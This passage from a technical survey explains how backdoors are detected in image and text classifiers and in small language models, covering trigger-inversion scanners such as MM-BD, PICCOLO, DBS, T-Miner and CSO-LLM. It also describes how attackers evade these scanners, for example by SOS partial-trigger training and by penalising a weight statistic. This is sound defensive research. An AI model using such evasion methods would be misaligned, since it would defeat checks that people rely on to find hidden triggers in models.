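The first term rewards a mask whose features give the correct label $y$. The second rewards leaving out features that give a wrong label, which should be the backdoor's features. The formula contains no target label. In the second step, the program trains a generator to alter clean images, keeping the ordinary features the same and changing the others as much as possible. The altered images should then contain something like the trigger.

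The method assumes that the two kinds of feature can be separated cleanly, which Xu, Liu and colleagues dispute. The formula has no penalty on the size of the mask, and the first term is easiest to satisfy by keeping every feature. They argue that the mask therefore tends to become all ones, which leaves no features in the second group. They found that the method can miss even a plain BadNets patch, whose effect on the features is less distinct than that of more elaborate triggers. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask fixed the problem in their tests.

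Their own detector, BAN, adds a second source of evidence. It changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that most increases errors on clean images. The resulting errors tend to collect at the target label if the network is backdoored, whereas in a clean network they are spread over many labels. They report that BAN's detection rate was on average about ten percentage points higher than that of the method of Xu, Huang and colleagues. BAN was also 1.4 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on a dataset with 200 classes.

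### MM-BD: detection without a trigger

MM-BD drops the reconstruction altogether. (It is the detector that Yang, Miller and Kesidis later improved with their penalty on class features, under the name MMBD.) For each label $c$, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, compute the largest lead that any image, however meaningless, can give it over its closest rival:

$$r_c=\max_x\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\ne c}g_k(x)\Big],$$

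where $g_c(x)$ is the raw score for label $c$, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The program looks for this lead by gradient ascent from 30 random images per label, and needs no clean data.

They expect the target label to have an unusually large lead because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned training image, whereas real birds or cars vary. The network therefore overfits to the trigger. A linear classifier with weights $w_c$ for each label $c$ shows the effect. Suppose that it classifies every training image correctly with a lead of at least $\tau$. For a clean image $x$ of class $s$, and the same image with a trigger $v$ added and the label changed to $t$, this means

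$$w_s\cdot x-w_t\cdot x\ge\tau,\qquad w_t\cdot(x+v)-w_s\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves $w_t\cdot v-w_s\cdot v\ge 2\tau$. The trigger alone therefore gives the target label a lead over $s$ of at least $2\tau$, twice the minimum lead for an ordinary image. This is only suggestive, because both figures are minimums and some image might give an ordinary label an even larger lead.

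To decide whether the largest lead $r_{\max}$ is abnormal, the program fits a bell-like but lopsided curve (a gamma distribution) to the leads of the other labels. If $H(r_{\max})$ is the share of this curve that lies below $r_{\max}$, then for $K$ labels the p-value is

$$1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

The program reports a backdoor if this is below 0.05. With ten labels, $r_{\max}$ has to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted curve.

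The next table gives the percentage of correct scans on CIFAR-10, from 30 models of each kind. For a backdoored model, a correct scan also has to identify the target label. The chessboard is a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57 | 93 | 87 |
| Patch, all source classes | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Patch, one source class | 93 | 47 | 90 |
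| Chessboard, all source classes | 100 | 67 | 90 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 67 | 27 | 87 |
| Blended noisy patch, all source classes | 33 | 90 | 100 |
| Blended noisy patch, one source class | 37 | 80 | 87 |

Of the three, only MM-BD did well in every row. Neural Cleanse found every chessboard trigger that worked on all classes, but it also flagged 43% of the clean models. ABS missed more than half of the patches that worked on one source class, which supports the criticism in *One-pixel Signature*. In smaller tests, MM-BD detected all ten warp backdoors and eight of ten input-aware ones. These rates are close to FeatureRE's, though the network design was slightly different.

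It is also fast. A scan took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 for ABS and 308 for Neural Cleanse. With 200 classes, it took a little over eight minutes, while Neural Cleanse took about three hours.

MM-BD makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance, but it assumes that the backdoor strongly affects the scores. It did worse on patches in the tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, where the attacker used as little poisoned data as possible. It also assumes a single target label, because it leaves only the largest lead out of the fitted curve. A class can have a large lead without any attacker if its real images all share one feature, or if it is heavily over-represented in the training data. Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe the problem of shared features as unsolved. It may explain their weaker results on three-dimensional point clouds, where MM-BD caught seven of ten backdoored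 models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones.

MM-BD gives a defender the target label but no trigger to show anyone or use for unlearning. Wang, Xiang and colleagues instead repair the network by capping every neuron's activation. With 20 clean images per class, this reduced a patch backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 1.8%. The chessboard trigger activates neurons only slightly more than clean images do, and its success rate stayed above 99%.

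### Triggers split between an image and a question

A visual question answering model takes a picture and a question about it, such as what colour the car is. An attacker can plant a dual-key backdoor in such a model, which needs one trigger in the picture and another in the question. Searching only for a patch or only for a phrase fails, because even the correct one doesn't activate the backdoor without the other.

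*TIJO* (2023), from SRI International and the University of Maryland, describes a search for the image trigger and the question trigger together. The obstacle is that many of these models use a separate object detector, which finds the objects in the picture and turns each one into a list of features before the model combines them with the question. TIJO therefore searches for the image trigger in the object features instead of the pixels, while also searching for the words of the question trigger. It adds the candidate features to every detected object, which proved critical to its success.

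On a public collection of backdoored question-answering models, TIJO achieved an AUC of 0.92 on dual-key backdoors, compared with 0.6 for the best methods that search only one kind of input. The gain depends on knowing that the trigger may have two parts. TIJO also reconstructs the visual half as a list of features, which does not directly show a defender what patch to look for in a photograph.

### Backdoors that stay inactive until someone adapts the model

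An attacker can plant a backdoor in a general image model that takes effect only after a developer adapts the model to a new task. *BadEncoder* (2021) did this with an image encoder, a network that outputs a list of features instead of a label. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label, so it cannot scan an encoder directly. *BadEncoder* reports running it on classifiers built from the backdoored encoder, where every anomaly index was below the detection threshold of 2.

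UNICORN can search such an encoder if the defender has an example image of the target class. It looks for a change that makes the features of any image resemble those of the example. For three target classes, the triggers it recovered worked on 97% of images in the adapted classifiers, about as often as the planted triggers. But the defender would have to try an example of every class an attacker might have chosen.

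*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in models adapted by visual prompt learning. The developer leaves the downloaded model unchanged and learns a border of pixels, called a prompt, that steers the model towards a new task when put around every image. The backdoor responds only when an image has both a learned prompt and the attacker's trigger. The developer learns the prompt later, so neither the attacker nor the person scanning the model knows in advance exactly what it will be. The attack still succeeded with prompts of a different shape from the one used to plant the backdoor.

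Yang, Wen and colleagues scanned six backdoored models that they had adapted to CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported all six as clean, with Neural Cleanse giving anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45. The researchers attribute the failure of most defences to the backdoor staying inactive unless the prompt and the trigger are both present. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they scanned the models with the prompt already in place. Three of the six also had no single target label, so the outlier test had little chance of flagging them. The failure to detect the other three is more worrying because each had one target label. A detector trained on 400 example models flagged both backdoored models of one network design but usually missed the four built on the other two designs.

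## Searching for trigger phrases in a text classifier

Text classifiers can have backdoors, just as image classifiers can. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and has the word "screenplay" as its trigger. The model labeled one scathing review negative with 91% confidence. Adding "screenplay" in the middle of the sentence changed the label to positive, with 95% confidence.

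To search for a trigger phrase with the patch method, we would have to find a text counterpart for each part of the method. Tokens replace pixels, an insertion point replaces the mask, and the length of the phrase replaces the area of the patch. Each substitution causes problems. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods that worked on images often failed on language, and that the TrojAI teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

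### Why the patch search does not carry over

A text classifier splits a review into tokens, then looks up each token's embedding in a table. BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, has 30,522 tokens, and each embedding is a list of 768 numbers. Everything after the lookup is smooth, so the gradient shows how a small change to an embedding would affect the output. But the choice of token is discrete, so a search can't change one word into another gradually, the way it can adjust how much a mask covers a pixel.

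Optimising the embedding and then taking the nearest real token may not solve this, because that token may not work as a trigger. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, one token lies at (4, 0) and another at (0, 4), and the classifier answers "positive" whenever both numbers are above 1.5. The point (2, 2) then flips every review, but neither token flips any. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to language models being trained only on the embeddings of real tokens, which leaves their behaviour between those embeddings largely undefined.

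Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) encountered the problem in *PICCOLO* with a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". Their search found an embedding that flipped the model's classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

Trying every phrase is impractical either way. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are $30{,}000^3 = 2.7 \times 10^{13}$ phrases of three tokens. Testing a thousand per second would take about 850 years. Some newer language models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, which gives $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ phrases. These counts assume that the person scanning knows where in the text to put the phrase.

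A trigger's size is also harder to minimize in text. Neural Cleanse starts with any mask that works and gradually shrinks it, but a phrase can only lose whole tokens. Starting with a long phrase is risky too because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it is easy to find a long sequence of words that flips the classification of every review, even in a clean model. Most text searches therefore fix the length in advance.

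The outlier test can never flag a model with only two labels, so it would be useless for a sentiment classifier even with a trigger for each label. Comparing a trigger's length with those of triggers from other models does not help much either, because a natural trigger in text can be a single word and still work almost every time. *CSO-LLM* tested a clean film-review classifier by adding single tokens to reviews. With "awful" added to positive reviews, the average probability of "positive" was only 0.08 higher than that of "negative". Some natural triggers are less obvious. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, studied clean models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions.

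### UAT: swapping one token at a time

Wallace and colleagues found the word "nobody" with a search usually called UAT (universal adversarial triggers). They designed it to attack clean models, and later researchers used it to scan for backdoors. The search starts with a phrase of real tokens and replaces them one at a time with other real tokens, so it never ends up in the gaps between token embeddings.

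The user chooses the length of the phrase and whether it goes at the front or the end of each input. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the". For each position $i$, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current token's embedding $e_i$, averaged over a batch of inputs, and looks for the token whose embedding $e'$ minimises

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} \ell .$$

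This estimates how much the loss would change if $e'$ replaced $e_i$. It takes one dot product per token in the vocabulary, which requires less computation than running the model once.

The estimate is least reliable for distant tokens. Suppose the current token is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1). The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 3 for a token at (−1, 1) and by 10 for one at (−3, 4). But the gradient describes the slope only at the current token, and the loss may rise again long before (−3, 4). UAT therefore keeps several of the most promising tokens for each position, for example 20, and measures the actual loss with each. Wallace and colleagues found that this greatly improved the results. They also found that keeping several partial phrases as the search moves from left to right made little difference for classifiers.

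UAT found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" when run on a clean sentiment classifier, with opinion words such as "amazing" excluded from the search. Adding this phrase to the front of positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. Searches from different starting points found phrases that worked about equally well, so even a clean model has many such phrases. A scanner that allows long phrases will find more of them.

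### GBDA: mixing tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, let the search move between tokens but give it a reason to end up at one. Their method, GBDA, keeps an adjustable score $\Theta_{i,j}$ for every token $j$ at every position $i$. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the model the weighted average of the embeddings:

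$$\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}, \qquad e_i = \sum_j \pi_{i,j}\, e(j).$$

Here $e(j)$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $g_{i,j}$ is random noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, that makes the search try different tokens. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without noise, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the first token has more than 99% of the weight, so the average is close to that token's embedding.

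Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the program can use the gradient to adjust the scores. Afterwards, it draws phrases of real tokens, using the scores as probabilities, and tests each phrase on the model.

GBDA, another attack on clean models, rewrote each text separately, with extra terms in the objective to keep the result fluent and close to the original meaning. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 95% to 2.5% on news articles and from 93% to 3% on film reviews. A backdoor scanner must find one phrase that works on many texts, so Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA to search for tokens that change the predicted label of a whole set of sentences. They then tested the highest-weighted tokens and their combinations.

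The adapted version failed on "immensity", which BERT's vocabulary splits into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA searched for three consecutive tokens, but the same three candidates, "im", "van" and "duty", ranked highest at every position. Together they flipped 70% of the sentences, and no combination of the top ten candidates did better. Nothing in the objective linked "im" at one position to "men" at the next.

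### PICCOLO: whole words and incomplete triggers

PICCOLO solves this by giving weights to whole words instead of tokens. It uses a list of about 7,000 common words and a table that converts each word to its tokens, padded to seven tokens. If the search raises the weight of "immensity", the weights of "im", "men" and "sity" rise together in the right order. This recovered the trigger for the TrojAI model above.

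The search also normalises the weights only once every 30 steps, whereas GBDA makes them add up to 1 at every step. Liu and colleagues found that normalising at every step kept the real trigger words from gaining enough weight to stand out.

PICCOLO searches for only two words, even though the planted phrase may be longer. It takes the 10 or 20 highest-weighted words from each of the two positions and tests them alone and in pairs. If any word or pair flips the classifier's label on more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

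A longer trigger can fail this test even when the search has found some of its words. In one TrojAI model, the planted phrase was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked well, but the three words "discern belief commentator" did. Because "commentator" ranked 330th in the search results, a program would have to test every set of three words from the top 330 to be sure of including this one. That is about six million sets, even ignoring word order.

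PICCOLO instead asks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of the likely words. BERT summarises each text in a single vector, which the classifier uses to choose a label. To see how a word $w$ affects this vector, the program adds $w$ at random positions to half of a set of sentences, and trains a simple linear classifier to tell from the summary vector whether the word is present. The weights $\theta_i$ of this linear classifier show which entries of the vector carry that information. The program then varies each entry $i$ over its normal range and records how far this moves the scores towards the target label, which gives the entry's importance $I_i$. The test statistic is

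$$d_w = \sum_i \theta_i\, I_i .$$

Suppose the vector has three entries and $\theta$ is (3, 0, 1). If the importances are (5, 1, 2), the entries that respond to the word also largely determine the label, and $d_w$ is 17. If they are (1, 5, 2), the label depends mainly on an entry that does not respond to the word, and $d_w$ is only 5. In the model with the seven-word trigger, the score for "belief" was 193. The highest score for the most likely word in a clean model was 119. PICCOLO reports a backdoor when the score is above 170, a threshold that Liu and colleagues chose from experience with such models.

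They measured what each part contributes on 480 test models from TrojAI's sixth round, half of them backdoored. The full method classified 91% of the models correctly. Accuracy fell to 82% with tokens in place of words, and to 77% without the sensitivity test.

PICCOLO detects backdoors less reliably when the trigger words are missing from its word list. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of such words, it detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. Longer lists that included the trigger words raised detection to between 83% and 87%, but their graphics card could hold at most 21,000 words.

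### DBS: changing the temperature during the search

Shen and colleagues return to mixtures of tokens in their method, DBS, and focus on the temperature. At a high temperature, the search easily finds a mixture that flips the label of every input but doesn't correspond to a real phrase. Lowering the temperature forces the search towards real tokens, but the loss then has many steep peaks and valleys, and the search gets stuck at a phrase that doesn't work.

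DBS starts its search at a high temperature and then lowers it. It relies on the planted trigger being a phrase of real tokens with a very low loss at any temperature. A high loss is therefore a sign that the search has missed the trigger, if there is one, whereas in most optimisation problems nobody can tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere.

The program checks the loss at regular intervals and halves the temperature if the loss is below a fixed bound. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search continues from a different point. It records a phrase only when each position has all its weight on one token and the loss is still below the bound. At the end, it reports a backdoor if the lowest loss it found is under a threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of the training models.

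Cooling and reheating both made the search more accurate. In a test on 60 backdoored and 60 clean models, the complete method found 54 of the backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model. Without cooling, it flagged 42 of the clean models, because clean models can also be triggered by mixtures that match no real phrase. Without reheating, it found only 45 of the backdoors.

DBS always searches for ten tokens. Wallace and colleagues had shown that ten words can change how a clean sentiment model classifies most reviews, so natural triggers are a serious risk. For sentiment models, Shen and colleagues guard against them by running the candidate phrase through a second model, known to be clean, and requiring that the phrase have no effect there. PICCOLO has a similar optional term. *CSO-LLM* objects that anyone who has a clean model for the same task could use that model instead.

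On the test models from three TrojAI rounds, DBS correctly identified whether a model was backdoored for 95% of the sentiment classifiers, 92% of the models that pick out names of people and places, and 91% of the question-answering models. UAT scored 85%, 90% and 78%. Unlearning the phrases that DBS recovered reduced the average attack success rate in 60 backdoored models from more than 95% to less than 10% in each task, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. But Shen and colleagues do not show that the recovered phrases match the planted ones.

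An attacker can make the low loss harder to find. In the SOS attack, the attacker adds correctly labeled training texts that contain only parts of the trigger phrase, so the backdoor responds only to the complete phrase. A candidate with most of the right words then looks no better than one with none. DBS still classified 87.5% of 40 models correctly, but only with a threshold of 1, compared with 0.3 for two other attacks. Someone scanning an unknown model would not know which threshold to use. An attacker can also train the backdoor to be less confident, but this makes the trigger less reliable. It worked only about half the time once DBS's accuracy had fallen to between 55% and 65%.

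### Using a text generator to propose triggers

T-Miner searches the vocabulary indirectly. It trains a small network to rewrite texts so that the classifier gives them a different label, then examines the words the network adds. T-Miner needs no clean set because the texts it rewrites are random strings of words from the classifier's vocabulary.

The network is trained with three goals: to keep the rewritten text close to the original, to make the classifier give it the target label, and to add nearly the same words to every text. The last goal steers the network towards a trigger, since ordinary rewriting would change each text differently. Without this goal, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models. T-Miner also tries the network's five most likely choices for each added word and keeps the phrases that flip at least 60% of the random texts.

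Some of these phrases will be natural triggers. To recognise the planted ones, T-Miner compares the classifier's internal activations for each phrase with those for 1,000 random phrases that receive the same label. It reports a backdoor if any candidate lies far from every group of other phrases. Because it looks for outliers among phrases instead of labels, it works even when the classifier has only two classes.

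In the original experiments, T-Miner flagged all 240 backdoored models and only three of 240 clean ones. (Azizi and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.75%, but these counts give 99.4%.) All three false alarms were restaurant-review models, flagged for phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect". The word "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews, so the classifiers had learned to rely on it much as they would on a planted trigger.

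T-Miner found every one-word trigger but rarely recovered a longer one in full. It recovered 16 of the 60 two-word triggers, 2 of the 60 three-word triggers and none of the four-word triggers. A fragment was usually enough to detect the backdoor. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", T-Miner found only "stuffed", but the phrase it generated, "goto stuffed wonderful", changed the classifier's label for 98% of the texts. Detection was less reliable when the attacker built the trigger from words that are very common in the training data. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, T-Miner missed 25 of 150 such models, and it recovered none of the trigger words in 63 of the models it did flag.

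The original results have not carried over to larger models. Most of the 2021 classifiers were small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Liu and colleagues ran T-Miner on 100 backdoored models from TrojAI's sixth round, which were built on larger language models, and it flagged only nine. They argue that a generator can't learn to produce complex triggers without prior information about what triggers look like.

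In *BADLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a large language model as the generator because it has already learned a great deal about text. They give Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) examples from the training data and ask it to describe any suspicious pattern. Llama then adds the pattern to clean texts and revises its description based on how the backdoored classifier responds. In their example, where the trigger was "cf", Llama picked out abbreviations like "cf" in some of the texts. It then added "cf" to a film review, and the classifier's answer flipped.

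This method requires the poisoned training set, which the person scanning a finished model doesn't have. It also uses this set to guess the target label, based on how quickly the model's confidence changes on each example. Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the method can repair a backdoored model, so their results don't show whether it can tell one from a clean model. Training the classifier on texts with the proposed triggers and correct labels reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The repair worked best on whole-sentence triggers, where the rate fell to about 5%, compared with 15% for single rare words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sentence is easier to find because part of it may be enough to activate the backdoor. For single words, some simpler defences did better on two of the three datasets.

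### What each search assumes about the phrase

The table lists what each method assumes, and its accuracy on sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's sixth round, where always guessing "clean" would score 50%.

| Method | Length | Position | Must the words be together? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | Fixed in advance | Front or end | Yes | 85% |
| GBDA, adapted | Fixed in advance | One insertion point | Yes | 70% |
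| PICCOLO | Two words, possibly from a longer phrase | Random in the sensitivity test | No, one word can be enough | 91% |
| DBS | Ten tokens | One insertion point | Yes | 95% |
| T-Miner | One to four words | Random | Tested together, but one word can be enough | 52% |
| BadLLM-TG | Not fixed | Not fixed | No | Not tested |

These figures come from two papers by largely the same team, which developed both leading methods and adapted the others. The gap between PICCOLO and DBS is small enough that it could depend on how the team set the thresholds, but GBDA and T-Miner clearly perform much worse on these models.

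A method can still detect a backdoor whose trigger violates one of its assumptions if finding part of the trigger is enough. Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 50 models with three-word triggers whose words were scattered across the text, and it detected all 50 because it found at least one trigger word for each. A wrong assumption about the trigger's position is harder to overcome. Some TrojAI triggers worked only in one half of a review, and some question-answering models responded only when the trigger was in the question. If the search inserts its candidates anywhere else, even the exact trigger phrase has no effect.

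## Setting aside words that naturally favour the target answer

Natural triggers are a particular problem when searching for phrases. A word of praise such as "masterpiece" makes a review classifier more likely to answer "positive", whether or not it has a backdoor. *CSO-LLM*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, shows that such words can push the planted trigger far down a scanner's list of candidates, and adds a penalty that brings it back to the top.

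### How ordinary words hide the trigger

Their main example is Flan-T5-small, a small language model they trained to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". They poisoned 0.5% of the negative reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and changing the label to "positive". The trigger worked on every test review. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean version.

To rank a candidate phrase $z$ for a target answer $t$, they add it to clean reviews that have a different correct answer $y$ and compute

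$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{-t}} \big[\,p(y \mid x, z) - p(t \mid x, z)\,\big],$$

where $D_{-t}$ is the set of those reviews. This is the average lead of the correct answer over the target, so a lower score means a stronger push towards the target. The lowest possible score is −1.

Of about 30,000 tokens, "Effective" ranks first with a score of 0.241 and "adept" third with 0.371. The trigger word "seriously" ranks only 830th, with 0.798. If the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, the average probability of "positive" is 38% after "Effective" and 10% after "seriously".

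Searching for whole phrases doesn't solve the problem. "Tell me seriously" scores −0.988, which means the model is almost certain of "positive", but it ranks 1,892nd among three-token phrases, behind many like "proficient deeply rocks". The score also can't be used to tell whether a model has a backdoor, since the best three-token phrase scores −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.997 in a clean one. Among single tokens, "bland" shifts the backdoored model's output the most, and it does so towards "negative", so a scanner that flagged the easiest answer to reach would name the wrong target.

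Li and colleagues argue that a scanner can safely ignore words that naturally favour the target answer because an attacker has good reason to avoid them. For example, "magnificent" looks out of place in a scathing review, so ONION, a filter that removes words a language model rates as unlikely in their context, could catch it when someone uses it as a trigger.

### Why a list of banned words fails

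Such words could be banned from the search, but nobody has a complete list for every task. The defender could also run the model on each token alone and ban those it classifies as positive with high probability. However, this would probably remove the trigger word, "seriously", too, because the backdoored model classifies it as positive with a probability of at least 98%.

Banning a fixed number of tokens works no better. The model scores 520 tokens as more positive than "seriously". Even if all 520 were among the 829 that rank ahead of "seriously" in the search, banning them would only raise it to 310th.

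The same team's earlier paper, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, instead used the released Flan-T5 model, before the team fine-tuned it, to identify positive words. This avoids relying on a model that may have learned the backdoor, but the length of the list of banned tokens depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 85% bans 1,789 tokens as positive, while 65% bans 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. The team chose 80%. Some positive words in other languages were still not banned and ranked near the top, including the Romanian "sănătos" ("healthy").

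DBS and PICCOLO can use a second, clean model to exclude words that naturally favour the target answer, but the defender may not have one. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to penalise candidates that don't read naturally. In one TrojAI model, the string "marven" pushed reviews towards the target more strongly than the planted trigger, "tale", and the penalty redirected the search to "tale". The penalty helps to exclude odd strings, but not phrases such as "a wonderful film", which read naturally and also push a review towards "positive".

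### Penalising the natural route to the answer

Li and colleagues adapt the penalty that Yang and colleagues developed for image classifiers. They check how each candidate changes the model's internal representation of a review, rather than banning words.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, in a chosen layer, when the model reads review $x$. The difference $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$, where $x$ is a negative review and $x'$ a positive one, is the natural direction from negative to positive. The difference $\phi(x,z) - \phi(x)$ is the change that the candidate $z$ makes to the negative review. The penalty is the average cosine between the two over all $n$ pairs of a negative and a positive review:

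$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\; \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

The cosine is high when the candidate makes a bad review look like a good one to the model. A planted trigger doesn't need to do that, because it can produce the target answer in another way. Most of the cosines for "Tell me seriously" are slightly negative, while those for the phrases that outrank it are clearly positive.

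The search then minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z).$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" has a penalty of 0.327 and a total score of $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 = 16.6$. "Seriously" has a penalty of 0.100 and a total of 5.8. "Seriously" therefore rises from 830th place to second, while "Effective" falls to 2,354th and "adept" to 4,350th. The published ranks do not all match the published scores. For example, "MUST" has a better total than "infectious" but a worse rank. At this weight, a difference of 0.04 in the cosine changes the total by more than the whole range of $M_t$, so the order depends mostly on the penalty.

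The 2025 paper used a simpler penalty, the cosine similarity between the model's activations for the candidate alone and its activations for positive reviews. With this penalty and the list of banned words, "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five backdoored models. The paper lists three-token phrases for two of these models, and "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one and second in the other. But the experiment used only ten small models, half of them clean, and a single trigger.

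The 2026 experiments also test a variant that compares the candidate's change with $\phi(x')$ itself instead of the difference $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$. Suppose the activations have two entries, with a negative review at (10, 1) and a positive one at (10, 3). A word like "adept" might move the negative review to (10, 2), a change of (0, 1), and a trigger word might move it to (11, 1), a change of (1, 0). The cosines with the difference between the reviews, (0, 2), are 1 for "adept" and 0 for the trigger word. The cosines with (10, 3) are 0.29 and 0.96, so the variant would penalise the trigger word more. In the experiments on Flan-T5-small, the search found far fewer backdoors with this variant than with the full penalty.

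### Growing a phrase one token at a time

To find a whole phrase, the program starts with the 20 best single tokens for a given target answer and extends them one token at a time. It tries each new token in different positions and keeps the best 20 phrases at each length. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%, then moves on to the next possible target.

Most of the cost comes from the extensions. If one pass over all single tokens takes time $\mathcal{T}$, then a search that keeps $N$ candidates and stops at length $J$ takes about

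$$K\Big(\mathcal{T} + N\mathcal{T}\sum_{j=2}^{J} j\Big)$$

for $K$ possible answers. The factor $j$ is the number of places where the new token can go. With 30,000 tokens and 50 reviews, one pass takes 1.5 million runs of the model. Keeping 20 candidates up to length three takes $1 + 20 \times (2+3) = 101$ times as many, or about 150 million runs per answer. Testing every three-token phrase would take about nine million times more.

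The penalty makes this search practical. Without it, the program would have to keep at least 830 candidates to retain "seriously", which would take about 41 times as long. Even with the penalty, scanning Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. The model's vocabulary has more than 150,000 tokens, but Li and colleagues searched only the 58,000 or so that are English text. They made the further assumption that the trigger would be in English, because a foreign word would stand out in an English review.

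The search also assumes that part of the trigger has some effect without the rest. Liu and colleagues had decided against this kind of search for PICCOLO because part of a trigger often has little effect. In their example with a seven-word trigger, "discern" belongs to a three-word fragment that works, but it is not the most effective word by itself, so a search that keeps only the best word at each step drops it. Keeping 20 candidates reduces this risk, but would not help much against the SOS attack, which trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. Li and colleagues did not test their method on SOS.

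A faster version optimises embeddings instead of choosing tokens. It adds one embedding at a time and adjusts it by gradient descent on the same score. This took 20 minutes on the same model. The resulting embeddings may not correspond to real words, so this version can be used to detect a backdoor and its target but not the trigger phrase.

Another way to save time would be to start from a token known to be in the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that ranks tokens using only a model's weights, without running the model, and reports that one of the trigger's tokens ranks first. If that token replaced the pool of 20 candidates, a search up to length three would need five passes instead of 101. However, an attacker can defeat this method by including the statistic as a penalty when planting the backdoor. This worked at every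 penalty strength Khilar tried, with no loss of accuracy or attack success.

### Comparing the scanners

Li and colleagues tested their method on four language models, two versions each of Flan-T5 and Qwen3, with up to 4 billion parameters. The models either judged film reviews or sorted questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", planted with either wrong or correct labels. The tests covered ten backdoored models for each combination and ten clean ones for each model and task.

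The penalty guides the search, but the final decision uses only the target answer's lead, averaged over the best five phrases. The faster version has just one result per answer, so it does no averaging. For film reviews, the program reports a backdoor if the lead is above 0.9. For the seven topics, it uses the same kind of p-value as MM-BD.

The table adds up the published results for the higher of two poisoning rates. A backdoor counts as found only if the scanner also identifies the right target. The "recovered" column is the share of the tokens in "Tell me seriously" that appear in the phrase the search returned. CLIBE, which looks for signs of a backdoor by altering the model's weights, does not return a phrase. The times are for Qwen3-0.6B on film reviews, and a dash means there is no published figure.

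| Method | Reviews: backdoors found (of 160) | Reviews: clean models flagged (of 40) | Topics: backdoors found (of 160) | Topics: clean models flagged (of 40) | Recovered | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, tokens | 152 | 3 | 153 | 2 | 94% | 1,400 |
| CSO, embeddings | 142 | 4 | 139 | 6 | – | 20 |
| Token search without penalty | 8 | 36 | 0 | 40 | 20% | – |
| PICCOLO | 120 | 6 | 35 | 2 | 6% | 60 |
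| DBS | 74 | 29 | 44 | 25 | 5% | 8 |
| CLIBE | 38 | 22 | 15 | 34 | – | 15 |
| UAT | – | – | – | – | 17% | 75 |
| GBDA | – | – | – | – | 2% | 20 |

The third row is the best evidence that the penalty helps, because that search differs only in omitting it. The search flagged nearly every clean model and almost never identified the right target in a backdoored one. The embedding version found most of the backdoors in a small fraction of the time, so a defender could run it first and then run the token search only on the models it flags.

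PICCOLO did fairly well on the film-review models, with few false alarms, but found only 35 of the 160 backdoors in the topic models. It flagged 69 of the 80 review models with the trigger "mb", which is not in its word list, so other words must have been enough to set off its tests. Its low recovery rate is not surprising, because Liu and colleagues designed it to detect a backdoor from a few likely words, not to reconstruct the exact phrase.

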